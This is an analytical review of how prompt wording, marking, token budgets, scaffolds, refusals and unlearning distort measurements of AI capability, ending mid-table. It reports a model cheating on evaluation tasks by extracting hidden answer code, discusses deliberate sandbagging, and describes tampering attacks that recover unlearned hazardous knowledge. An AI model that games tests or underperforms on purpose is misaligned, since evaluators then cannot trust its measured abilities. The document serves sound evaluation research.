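The researchers could put any of the open models they compared in first place by choosing the separator used in the prompt, such as a line break or a space. On a simple task of looking up an entry in a list, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The separator seems to affect which part of the prompt the model uses. On the same task, the model's attention to the right entry was 25% higher with line breaks between entries than with spaces.

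The size of the effect depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open models' scores had standard deviations of less than two points. On CommonsenseQA, the larger Llama model's scores varied more than the smaller one's, ranging from 35% to 75%. A model's prompt sensitivity on one test is therefore not a reliable guide to its sensitivity on another.

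The evidence from medicine is weaker than it sounds. Alkaeed tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions and warns that rewording can change clinical advice. In one example, reordering the sentence changed the model's diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. But the measured effects were small. Replacing words lowered the share of valid responses by two to three points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by five to six. With 100 questions, a fall of five points is only about twice its standard error. The paper's conclusion calls these figures accuracy, but the paper defines the measure as the share of valid responses, and its results table has no row for correct answers.

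### A different best prompt for each question

Average scores can hide how much a prompt's wording affects the result. Suppose a test has two questions, and the model gets only the first right with prompt A and only the second right with prompt B. The model scores 50% with either prompt, so an evaluator who compares averages would conclude that the wording makes no difference, even though switching prompts changed the result on both questions.

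Sadrieh measures how often this happens. For each question, he takes the gap between the model's best and worst score across prompts, then averages these gaps to get the local span. The global span is the gap between the prompt with the best average and the one with the worst. His interaction fraction is:

1 − global span / local span

A comparison of the best and worst prompts overall can miss some of the variation on individual questions. The fraction it misses is 0 if the same prompt is best on every question and another is worst on every question. In the example with two questions, it is 1. Sadrieh calculated this fraction for four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which he had trained in various ways, on 11 sets of language and reasoning questions. It averaged 54%.

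The figure was lower for the larger models, at 41% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model compared with 66% for the smallest one. It doesn't show whether a prompt really suits a question or just happened to tip a borderline answer. That distinction doesn't matter much to an attacker who can check whether an answer works.

### The model or the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from bad marking. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often don't let the model write an answer. Instead, they use log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its choice. On open questions, they may use a program that searches the answer for exact wording. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "fifty years", one such program gives it half marks. A change of prompt can then change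 the score by changing how the model words its answer, even though the answer is still right.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared the usual scoring with a language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The difference was large for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring, its score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92.

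On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the usual scoring software already recognises equivalent expressions, using a language model as the judge made almost no difference. This fits the explanation, since good marking should give stable results whether a program or a language model does it. Scores for two older models also became much steadier under the judge, so the effect isn't just due to newer models being better. Three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judge.

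This casts doubt on some of Su and colleagues' results. They appear to have used log-likelihood scoring for the open models, since they say they had to switch methods for GPT-4o because OpenAI's service doesn't give access to the probabilities. They instead used a program that looks for the chosen letter in GPT-4o's written answer. The first version couldn't read the answers properly, so they wrote another. Some of GPT-4o's drop to 33% could therefore have happened because the program failed to recognise its answers.

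Both papers also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Su and colleagues reported average scores of 44% for Llama and 61% for Gemma, while Hua and colleagues, using a judge, reported 83% and 90%. The prompts differed too, so marking may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is far larger than the effect of any separator on that benchmark.

Hua and colleagues' data show that some sensitivity remains. When the students marked answers to 50 of the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 68% of them. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the mixed results on the other 16 problems, because the questions weren't multiple-choice. The templates also came with different worked examples, though, so wording may not be the only cause. The averages stayed steady because a template that gained a few problems lost about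 as many others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model was consistent across all 12 templates on only 52%.

Hua and colleagues seem to be right that bad marking accounts for many of the largest published swings in average scores, but they haven't shown that wording rarely matters on a particular problem. The dispute is less important than it looks for someone worried about a false negative, because the model appears less capable than it is whether the marking missed a right answer or the prompt failed to bring one out. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since trying more prompts is a poor way to fix a bad marking program.

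None of these studies tested a dangerous capability. The medical exam is closest in subject, but answering an exam question is very different from helping someone make a weapon. The studies also used short questions rather than long tasks in which an agent takes many steps. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most research on phrasing has this limitation, and that an agent's misreading of its instructions can affect everything it does afterwards. But an agent that sees an error message may be able to recover from a bad start, so it isn't obvious that long tasks are more sensitive to wording overall.

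In some experiments with agents, wording had a large effect on propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. *Read and Ignore* (2026) left agents to do as they liked and ran each wording ten times. In one setting, Llama-3.1-8B produced something in all ten runs after "Do whatever you would like to do" but in only five after "No task has been assigned to you". *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a similar result for moral dilemmas, in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's preferences. Neither result shows how much wording affects what a model can do when it has a clear goal.

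### Adding the prompt to the margin of error

Suppose a model scores 30% on 200 questions. The usual standard error takes account only of the choice of questions:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 3.24 percentage points

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%. Now suppose that the model's average score varies from one reasonable prompt to another with a standard deviation of 6 points, as Gemma's did on MMLU. The evaluator has in effect drawn one prompt at random from all those she could have written. Independent sources of error add as squares, so with k prompts the standard error of the average is:

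√(3.24² + 6²/k)

With one prompt, it is 6.8 points, and the interval widens to between 17% and 43%. With ten prompts, each run on all 200 questions, it is 3.8 points. Adding more prompts can't bring it below about 3.2, because they all face the same questions. (This is the same problem as the clustering that reduces a test's effective sample size.)

The dispute over marking matters a lot here. If better marking reduced the standard deviation between prompts from 6 points to 1, which is closer to what Hua and colleagues found, the standard error with a single prompt would fall from 6.8 points to 3.4. An evaluator can't tell which figure applies to her test without trying several prompts.

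An evaluator who only wants the average score across ten prompts doesn't need to run all 200 questions with each prompt, which takes 2,000 runs. She could give each prompt a different 20 of the questions, for 200 runs in total, and the standard error of the average would still be about 3.8 points. But a score based on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so she would know very little about any one prompt and could hardly tell which was best.

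### The average prompt or the best one?

Averaging results over prompts is a reasonable way to compare two models or to predict how well ordinary users will do. But an attacker who can tell which prompts work will use the best one he finds. The definition of capability that Harding and Sharadin discuss likewise requires only one set-up that works.

If the scores for different prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of ten prompts would score about 39% on average, which is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 would score about 45%, and the best of 1,000 about 49%. If a developer's capability threshold were 40%, the mean score would be well below it and the best of ten just below it, but an attacker who tried 100 prompts would probably find one that exceeded it.

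Real scores may not follow a normal distribution. If they did, the best of 30 should be about two standard deviations above the mean. In Su and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B's best separator on MMLU scored 3.3 standard deviations above the model's mean, and Gemma's best on ARC-Challenge scored 5.0 above. GPT-4o's best on MMLU was only 1.1 above, because most separators did fairly well and a few did terribly. Assuming a normal distribution would therefore have underestimated the best score for the first two models and overestimated it for GPT-4o.

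The best prompt may not resemble any the evaluator has tried. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 22% and 51% on CommonsenseQA across the 30 separators. When Su and colleagues added a line telling the model which separator they were using, the scores ranged from 28% to 74%. An evaluator who had tried only the 30 original prompts would have had no sign that the model could reach 74%. The step-by-step sentence that Kojima and colleagues tested produced an even larger gain of 61 points. If scores from rewordings of the plain prompt had a standard deviation of 6 points, that gain would be ten standard deviations above the mean, and random rewording would almost never find it.

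An attacker can also choose a different prompt for each target. On the 16 mathematics problems where GPT-4.1-mini's result depended on the template, someone who could check the answers would have solved all 16 by trying every template. The average score across templates is lower than that, and so is the score of the best single template unless it solved all 16.

This argument is weaker when the attacker can't recognise success. Someone writing an attack program can run it to see whether it works, but someone following instructions for growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks, and might not know why it failed. Without feedback, he has little basis for picking the best prompt, so his results will be closer to the average across prompts. He could still find a good prompt on a similar but harmless task and hope that it carries over. For dangerous capabilities, it is usually safer to measure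 what the model can do with the best prompt, although this may overstate the danger from people who can't check their results.

### What more prompts can and can't fix

The most obvious remedy is to test with many prompts. This gives a better estimate of the average result, but only for the sort of prompt the evaluator thought to include. If all the prompts are paraphrases of one set of instructions, they can't show what would happen with a different strategy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* checked 262 reworded prompts and acknowledges that this doesn't rule out an effect from other rewordings.

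Evaluators can also report the range of scores across prompts instead of a single score. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether small models are reliable enough for narrow jobs inside an agent. It reports the lowest and highest scores from the original prompt and three paraphrases, on the grounds that a result from one prompt is fragile. This helps readers see whether a conclusion depends on the prompt. But the paraphrases were deliberately neutral, not written to raise the score, so the highest score isn't an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

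The range between the best and worst prompts' scores also grows with the number of prompts. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected range is about 12 points for four prompts and 25 for 30. A study with more prompts will therefore tend to report a larger range even if the model is no more sensitive to wording. Publishing the score for every prompt avoids this problem and lets readers see the highest scores as well as the typical ones.

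Developers could instead train the model to be less sensitive to wording, which would make a test with one prompt more representative. Sadrieh found that when he trained a model on several phrasings of the same example, the phrasings pushed 57% of its parameters in conflicting directions. Resolving these conflicts during training nearly halved the variation on individual questions in the two small models where he updated every parameter. A model trained this way could still have abilities that none of the tested phrasings bring out.

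To estimate what an attacker could get from a model, the evaluator has to search for good prompts, and there are often better ones to find. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covered 26 types of paraphrase, 120 tasks and five chat models, and found that particular changes to the prompts could raise the models' scores. Prompt optimisation automates the search. Sadrieh describes methods that replace words one at a time according to their effect on a batch of practice tasks, and others that have the model criticise and rewrite its own prompt.

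The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of tasks and score it on another. Otherwise she will partly be selecting for luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, with a true score of 30%, and she tests each on its own 200 questions. The highest of the ten scores will still be about 35% on average. If she then runs the winning prompt on fresh questions, its expected score is 30%. In a safety test, overstating the model's capability is the more cautious error, but it could hide the fact that the search for a better prompt achieved nothing.

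Even a score on fresh tasks is only a lower bound on the model's capability, since a longer search might find a better prompt. Prompt optimisation also needs some successes to learn from. If the model fails every practice task with every prompt, the search has no basis for choosing between prompts. This is most likely when the model seems to lack the capability, which is also when the developer most wants to know whether a better prompt exists.

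An evaluator can optimise the prompt on easier tasks, where the model sometimes succeeds, and then use it on the hard ones. This works only if the same prompt suits both. In the small models Sadrieh tested, the best prompt often changed between questions in the same benchmark. An evaluator would therefore need to check that a prompt carries over before treating failure on the hard tasks as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

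## How much do token budgets, tools and scoring change the result?

Even the best prompt won't help an agent that runs out of tokens before it finishes. In a typical hacking test, the evaluator gives the agent an isolated computer and asks it to find a flag, a secret piece of text that only someone who breaks into the target can read. On each turn, the model gives a command, and the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. The test ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, turns, time or money.

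Rereading the history uses up tokens quickly. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and so on, so 50 turns use about 2.5 million tokens, although the history is only 100,000 tokens long by the end. A budget 20 times larger would allow only about 220 turns, and by then the history would be longer than some models can read at once. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. If the scaffold did this every 65 turns and the summaries were short, the larger budget would allow more than 700 turns.

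A test can also stop a capable agent in less obvious ways. The scaffold may delete something the agent needs to remember, lack a useful tool, or accept only one answer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming agents, one scaffold cut off every command after 30 seconds. Two others gave the agent a different copy of a program from the one the grading software used, which made the grading software crash on the agent's work in 13 trials.

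### From 10 million tokens to 50 million

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to think a modest token budget was enough. Most models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mainly increased the cost. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that this had changed for hacking. AISI and the security company Irregular had each run some of their private tests on older models and on models released in November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The newer models gained more from the extra budget than the older ones did, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

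The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens "might" reach 30% at 50 million. That increase takes 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

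AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with the 50-million-token limit. If costs rose in proportion to the number of tokens, a run with 1.25 billion tokens would cost $250. A criminal with one valuable target could easily afford that, but an evaluator who wanted five attempts at each of 70 tasks would have to pay almost $90,000 per model.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the token budget is small, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the lowest point to avoid overspending. That point is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it could be a bad place to stop a safety test, since some attackers would pay well above the lowest cost for a single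 success.

AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Its data also covered only hacking.

### Seven benchmarks

Three months later, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) applied the same approach to other fields. It covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, although only two of the models took all seven. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted every task in five of the benchmarks ten times. The scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right in five of the attempts, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other five. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if they kept submitting the same answer. The other two benchmarks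 were hacking tests that AISI had already run, with five attempts per task and feedback on whether answers were right in every attempt.

This table shows how much the average score rose in the main experiment when the researchers increased the token budget from the top of the range published tests normally use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
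|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
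| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro as having little room for scores to rise beyond the usual token budgets, which is misleading for TerminalBench. They raised its budget by only 37%, and the score was still climbing almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because they used only 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points means solving 1.4 more problems.

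The researchers considered a curve flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was below one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit, as were all ten models on a set of 71 short hacking tasks (limit 50 million tokens) and three of the five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack (limit 100 million). On HealthBench, all six had flattened within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early while the newer ones generally kept improving, so a budget that is large enough for older models may be too small for newer ones.

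The number of answers the scaffold accepts also matters. Allowing more than one submission raised the success rate by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 9 when it wasn't.

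McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them worked. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median because the benchmark gives partial credit. On the other three benchmarks, the rate rose by only three to six points. Splitting helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long attempt. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve with a given sum of money therefore has to try more than one way of spending it.

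### Longer tasks need more tokens

Dangerous tasks often take skilled people days or weeks, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) suggests that these are the tasks a fixed budget is most likely to cut off. The researchers took 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks and compared how long each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship was roughly a power law:

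tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens. For example, The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The evidence that longer tasks take more tokens is stronger than the evidence for how many more they take. AISI also says that a minute-long task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. With an exponent of 1, going from a minute to an hour would multiply the tokens by 60, but these figures imply a factor of about 1,000. AISI had not yet published the full analysis. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so they can't show how many tokens the unsolved ones would have taken.

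Token budgets have a large effect on time horizon estimates. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate of the 80% horizon for the best models rose from about two hours to 14. The trend in horizons over the past year also became about 60% steeper. An evaluator using the smaller budget would have underestimated both what the best models could do and how fast they were improving.

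The same post says that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found only tiny gains, but they started from larger budgets of 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Their starting budget on SWE-Bench Pro was above the whole range in the July post. When someone reports that a bigger budget made no difference, it helps to know how big the budget already was.

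### When more tokens don't help

In several tests, including HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another such test, in which government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and the easier InterCode. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million barely changed the success rate, even though one of the models, Model E, had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

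Model E's transcripts help explain this. In 55% of its runs, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one turn to the next, and in 29% it made the same tool call at least three times in a row. This repetition used up tokens without bringing it closer to a solution.

Defensive work may also depend less on the budget. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had agents investigate a simulated security breach by searching network activity records. When they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. The 95% interval for the change was −4.9 to +6.9 points. On Cybench, the same model gained 10 points when its limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19. Kassianik and colleagues think extra spending on the defensive task often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important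 clue.

The defensive result calls for caution. The agents also had a limit of 250 messages, which DeepSeek v4 Flash reached in 8 of 93 runs with the lower spending limit and 14 of 93 with the higher one, so some of the extra money may have gone unused. GPT-5.5 gained 7 points on the same questions when it could spend more than $0.80. The questions are also old and public, and agents may already have known some of the answers, which would reduce their need for a large budget. GPT-5.5 got 55% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 got 50% with no tools or records to search.

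### What a flat curve can show

A flat curve of score against token budget is evidence that more tokens won't help the model in that set-up. The curve may be flat because of a real limit on what the model can do, or for some other reason.

Sometimes a larger budget appears not to help a model because of how the evaluators calculated the gain. Kassianik and colleagues measured how much each model gained on Cybench by spending more than $0.80, and the gain for DeepSeek v4 Pro was exactly zero. As they point out, they had stopped that model at $0.75, so the result had to be zero.

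The HealthBench curve is harder to interpret because it was flat from 16,000 tokens onwards, even though second and third submissions improved the answers and ten separate attempts did much better than one. The useful resubmissions probably came early, before the model had used many tokens. Once a model has settled on a mediocre answer, starting again may help a lot even if working on the same answer for longer doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues say the flat curve could be due to the limits of the models' medical knowledge, a poor scaffold or a problem with the grading.

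A faulty test environment can also limit the score. In the joint exercise, an automated scan of the InterCode transcripts found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of about 40 hard tasks, but in very few easy ones. A larger token budget won't help a model solve a task that needs a connection the environment doesn't have.

Evaluators can judge whether a larger token budget would help partly by checking how the failed runs ended. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, more than a third ended because the model ran out of tokens, and a larger budget is much more likely to help with runs like these. But a model can also run out of tokens while repeating itself without making progress, as Model E did, so evaluators have to read some of the transcripts too.

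A positive control, here a model that completes the task, can rule out a broken environment. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. The newer of the two Mythos Preview versions AISI tested finished the whole attack in some runs, so the task was solvable. Sonnet 4.5's low plateau is therefore better evidence of a limit in the model than a low plateau would be on a task that had never been solved.

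Another, subtler problem is that researchers usually draw these curves by running the agent once with a large budget and working out where it would have been if they had stopped it earlier. In a July 2026 note on measures of capability, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, points out that someone with a day to do a job will approach it differently from someone with a week. Ideally, evaluators would tell the agent its budget and how they will score it. METR says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

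If a model's score stays flat over at least a tenfold increase in the token budget, that is good evidence of a real limit on its ability, provided that no other limit ended the runs, fresh attempts don't help either, and a person or program has solved the task in the same environment. Even then, the evidence applies only to the scaffold tested.

### Better tools

Google had already shown in 2024 how much a scaffold can matter. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 included tests of whether models could find and exploit memory errors in software. None of the models came close to passing, according to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research* (June 2024). Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, then built a scaffold called Naptime, with tools for this sort of work, to see whether models could follow the systematic approach of a human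 security researcher. The models did better on Meta's tests with Naptime, so the original failures hadn't shown the limit of what language models could do.

Taking tools away can make a model look less efficient as well as less capable. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues removed the tool for running Python programs but left Python installed on the computer. Both models ran it from the command line instead, and their success rates fell only slightly. But on InterCode, token use rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for the other model. With a tight budget, they might have run out of tokens before finishing, and doubling that budget would still have left them far short of what they needed.

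Comparisons that change only the scaffold give very different results:

- Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found differences of up to 28 percentage points for a Claude Opus model on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.
- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from several sources. On one leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a programming scaffold and 34% with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%.
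- *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% with the scaffold Claude Code and 70% with Codex, but GLM-5.1's score changed by less than one point between scaffolds.
- In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

The last result understates the scaffold's effect. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so most of the variance comes from differences between tasks and from luck. If about half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of almost three points between scaffolds, and 2.7% to about eight points between models. Three points is still a small effect, but all the scaffolds in that test were built for programming, whereas the leaderboard's large gaps came from comparing a specialised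 scaffold with a general one. The choice of scaffold probably matters most when one of the options lacks something the model needs for the task.

The scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also affected token use. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. With a budget of 2 million tokens per task, the choice of scaffold could have made a big difference to its score.

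The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, offers some evidence that they do. On a set of programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34% and 54% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. But the second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models. Starace predicted before his experiment that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

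### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by trial and error. The score measures how few actions the player takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored up to 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and up to 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

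The two scaffolds differ in what they keep from one turn to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts the history when it gets long.

The headline figures come from runs with different settings for how much reasoning the model does, and the gap is wider when the settings match. On "high", the model scored 54.8% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. On "low", it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the standard scaffold. Lower spending doesn't explain the gap, since the best run with the standard scaffold cost about $26,000 and the best with the Provider Adapter about $19,000. On games that the model solved with both, the Provider Adapter used 49%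 fewer tokens.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done badly. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6 Astra supports OpenAI's explanation.

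ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) traces a widely repeated comparison of this kind, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had repeated it.

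For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the relevant one. OpenAI offers retained reasoning and compaction to outside programmers, so an attacker with ordinary access could turn them on. An evaluator who used only the standard scaffold would have underestimated what that attacker could do with the model.

### When the scoring is too generous

Most of the problems above make a model look less capable than it is, but scoring can also make it look more capable, even when the software correctly recognises right answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of the model's submissions was right, whether or not the model could identify it. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting any right submission, like scoring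 a model on its best prompt, overstates the results that people who can't check the answers would get.

Cheating can have a much larger effect. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold. By cheating, it means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it counted these attempts:

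| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. If the model cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success can overstate its ability, because copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have done the work. It does show some skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which would matter in a hacking test. Leaving out the attempts avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

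METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

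## Can a model have a capability that it does not show?

A model can do worse on a test than it could, even with a good prompt, plenty of tokens and fair scoring. It may refuse the task. Its developer may have trained it not to use some knowledge without removing that knowledge. Or it may sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose.

### Refusals

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a chatbot will often also refuse test questions about dangerous topics. OpenAI had this problem in 2025 when it prepared to publish the parameters of a model called gpt-oss. One of its tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer.

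That zero greatly understated what the model knew about biology. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the experts.

The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only model. OpenAI made one by giving gpt-oss further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general benchmarks.

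How much refusals matter depends on the test. Most of OpenAI's biology tests ask about ordinary laboratory work, and the released model rarely refused those. It never refused the hacking tests. The researchers used an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, for comparison. It refused hacking tasks only 0.7% of the time, so they did not use a helpful-only version of it. If a developer publishes a refusal rate beside each score, readers can see which low scores might be due to refusals.

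A helpful-only model can still hold back. Redwood Research points out that helpful-only training removes a bad habit only if the habit shows up during the training. A general reluctance to do harm probably would show up, as long as the developer included some dangerous tasks. But a model that underperformed only on a few strategically important tests might never do so during training, so the training would not correct it. Redwood also worries about models that imitate people. If a tester asks such a model to fool a detector that reads the model's internal activations, it may write what a person would write instead of working out how to do it.

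### Knowledge that training has covered up

Some developers go beyond training a model to refuse requests and try to remove one area of its knowledge while leaving the rest intact. They do this through further training, called unlearning.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that has some bearing on weapons. It has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers then tried to get the knowledge back, either with specially constructed prompts or by tampering, which means changing the model's parameters or its internal activations. This table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for four of the methods, along with a score for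 general conversation:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

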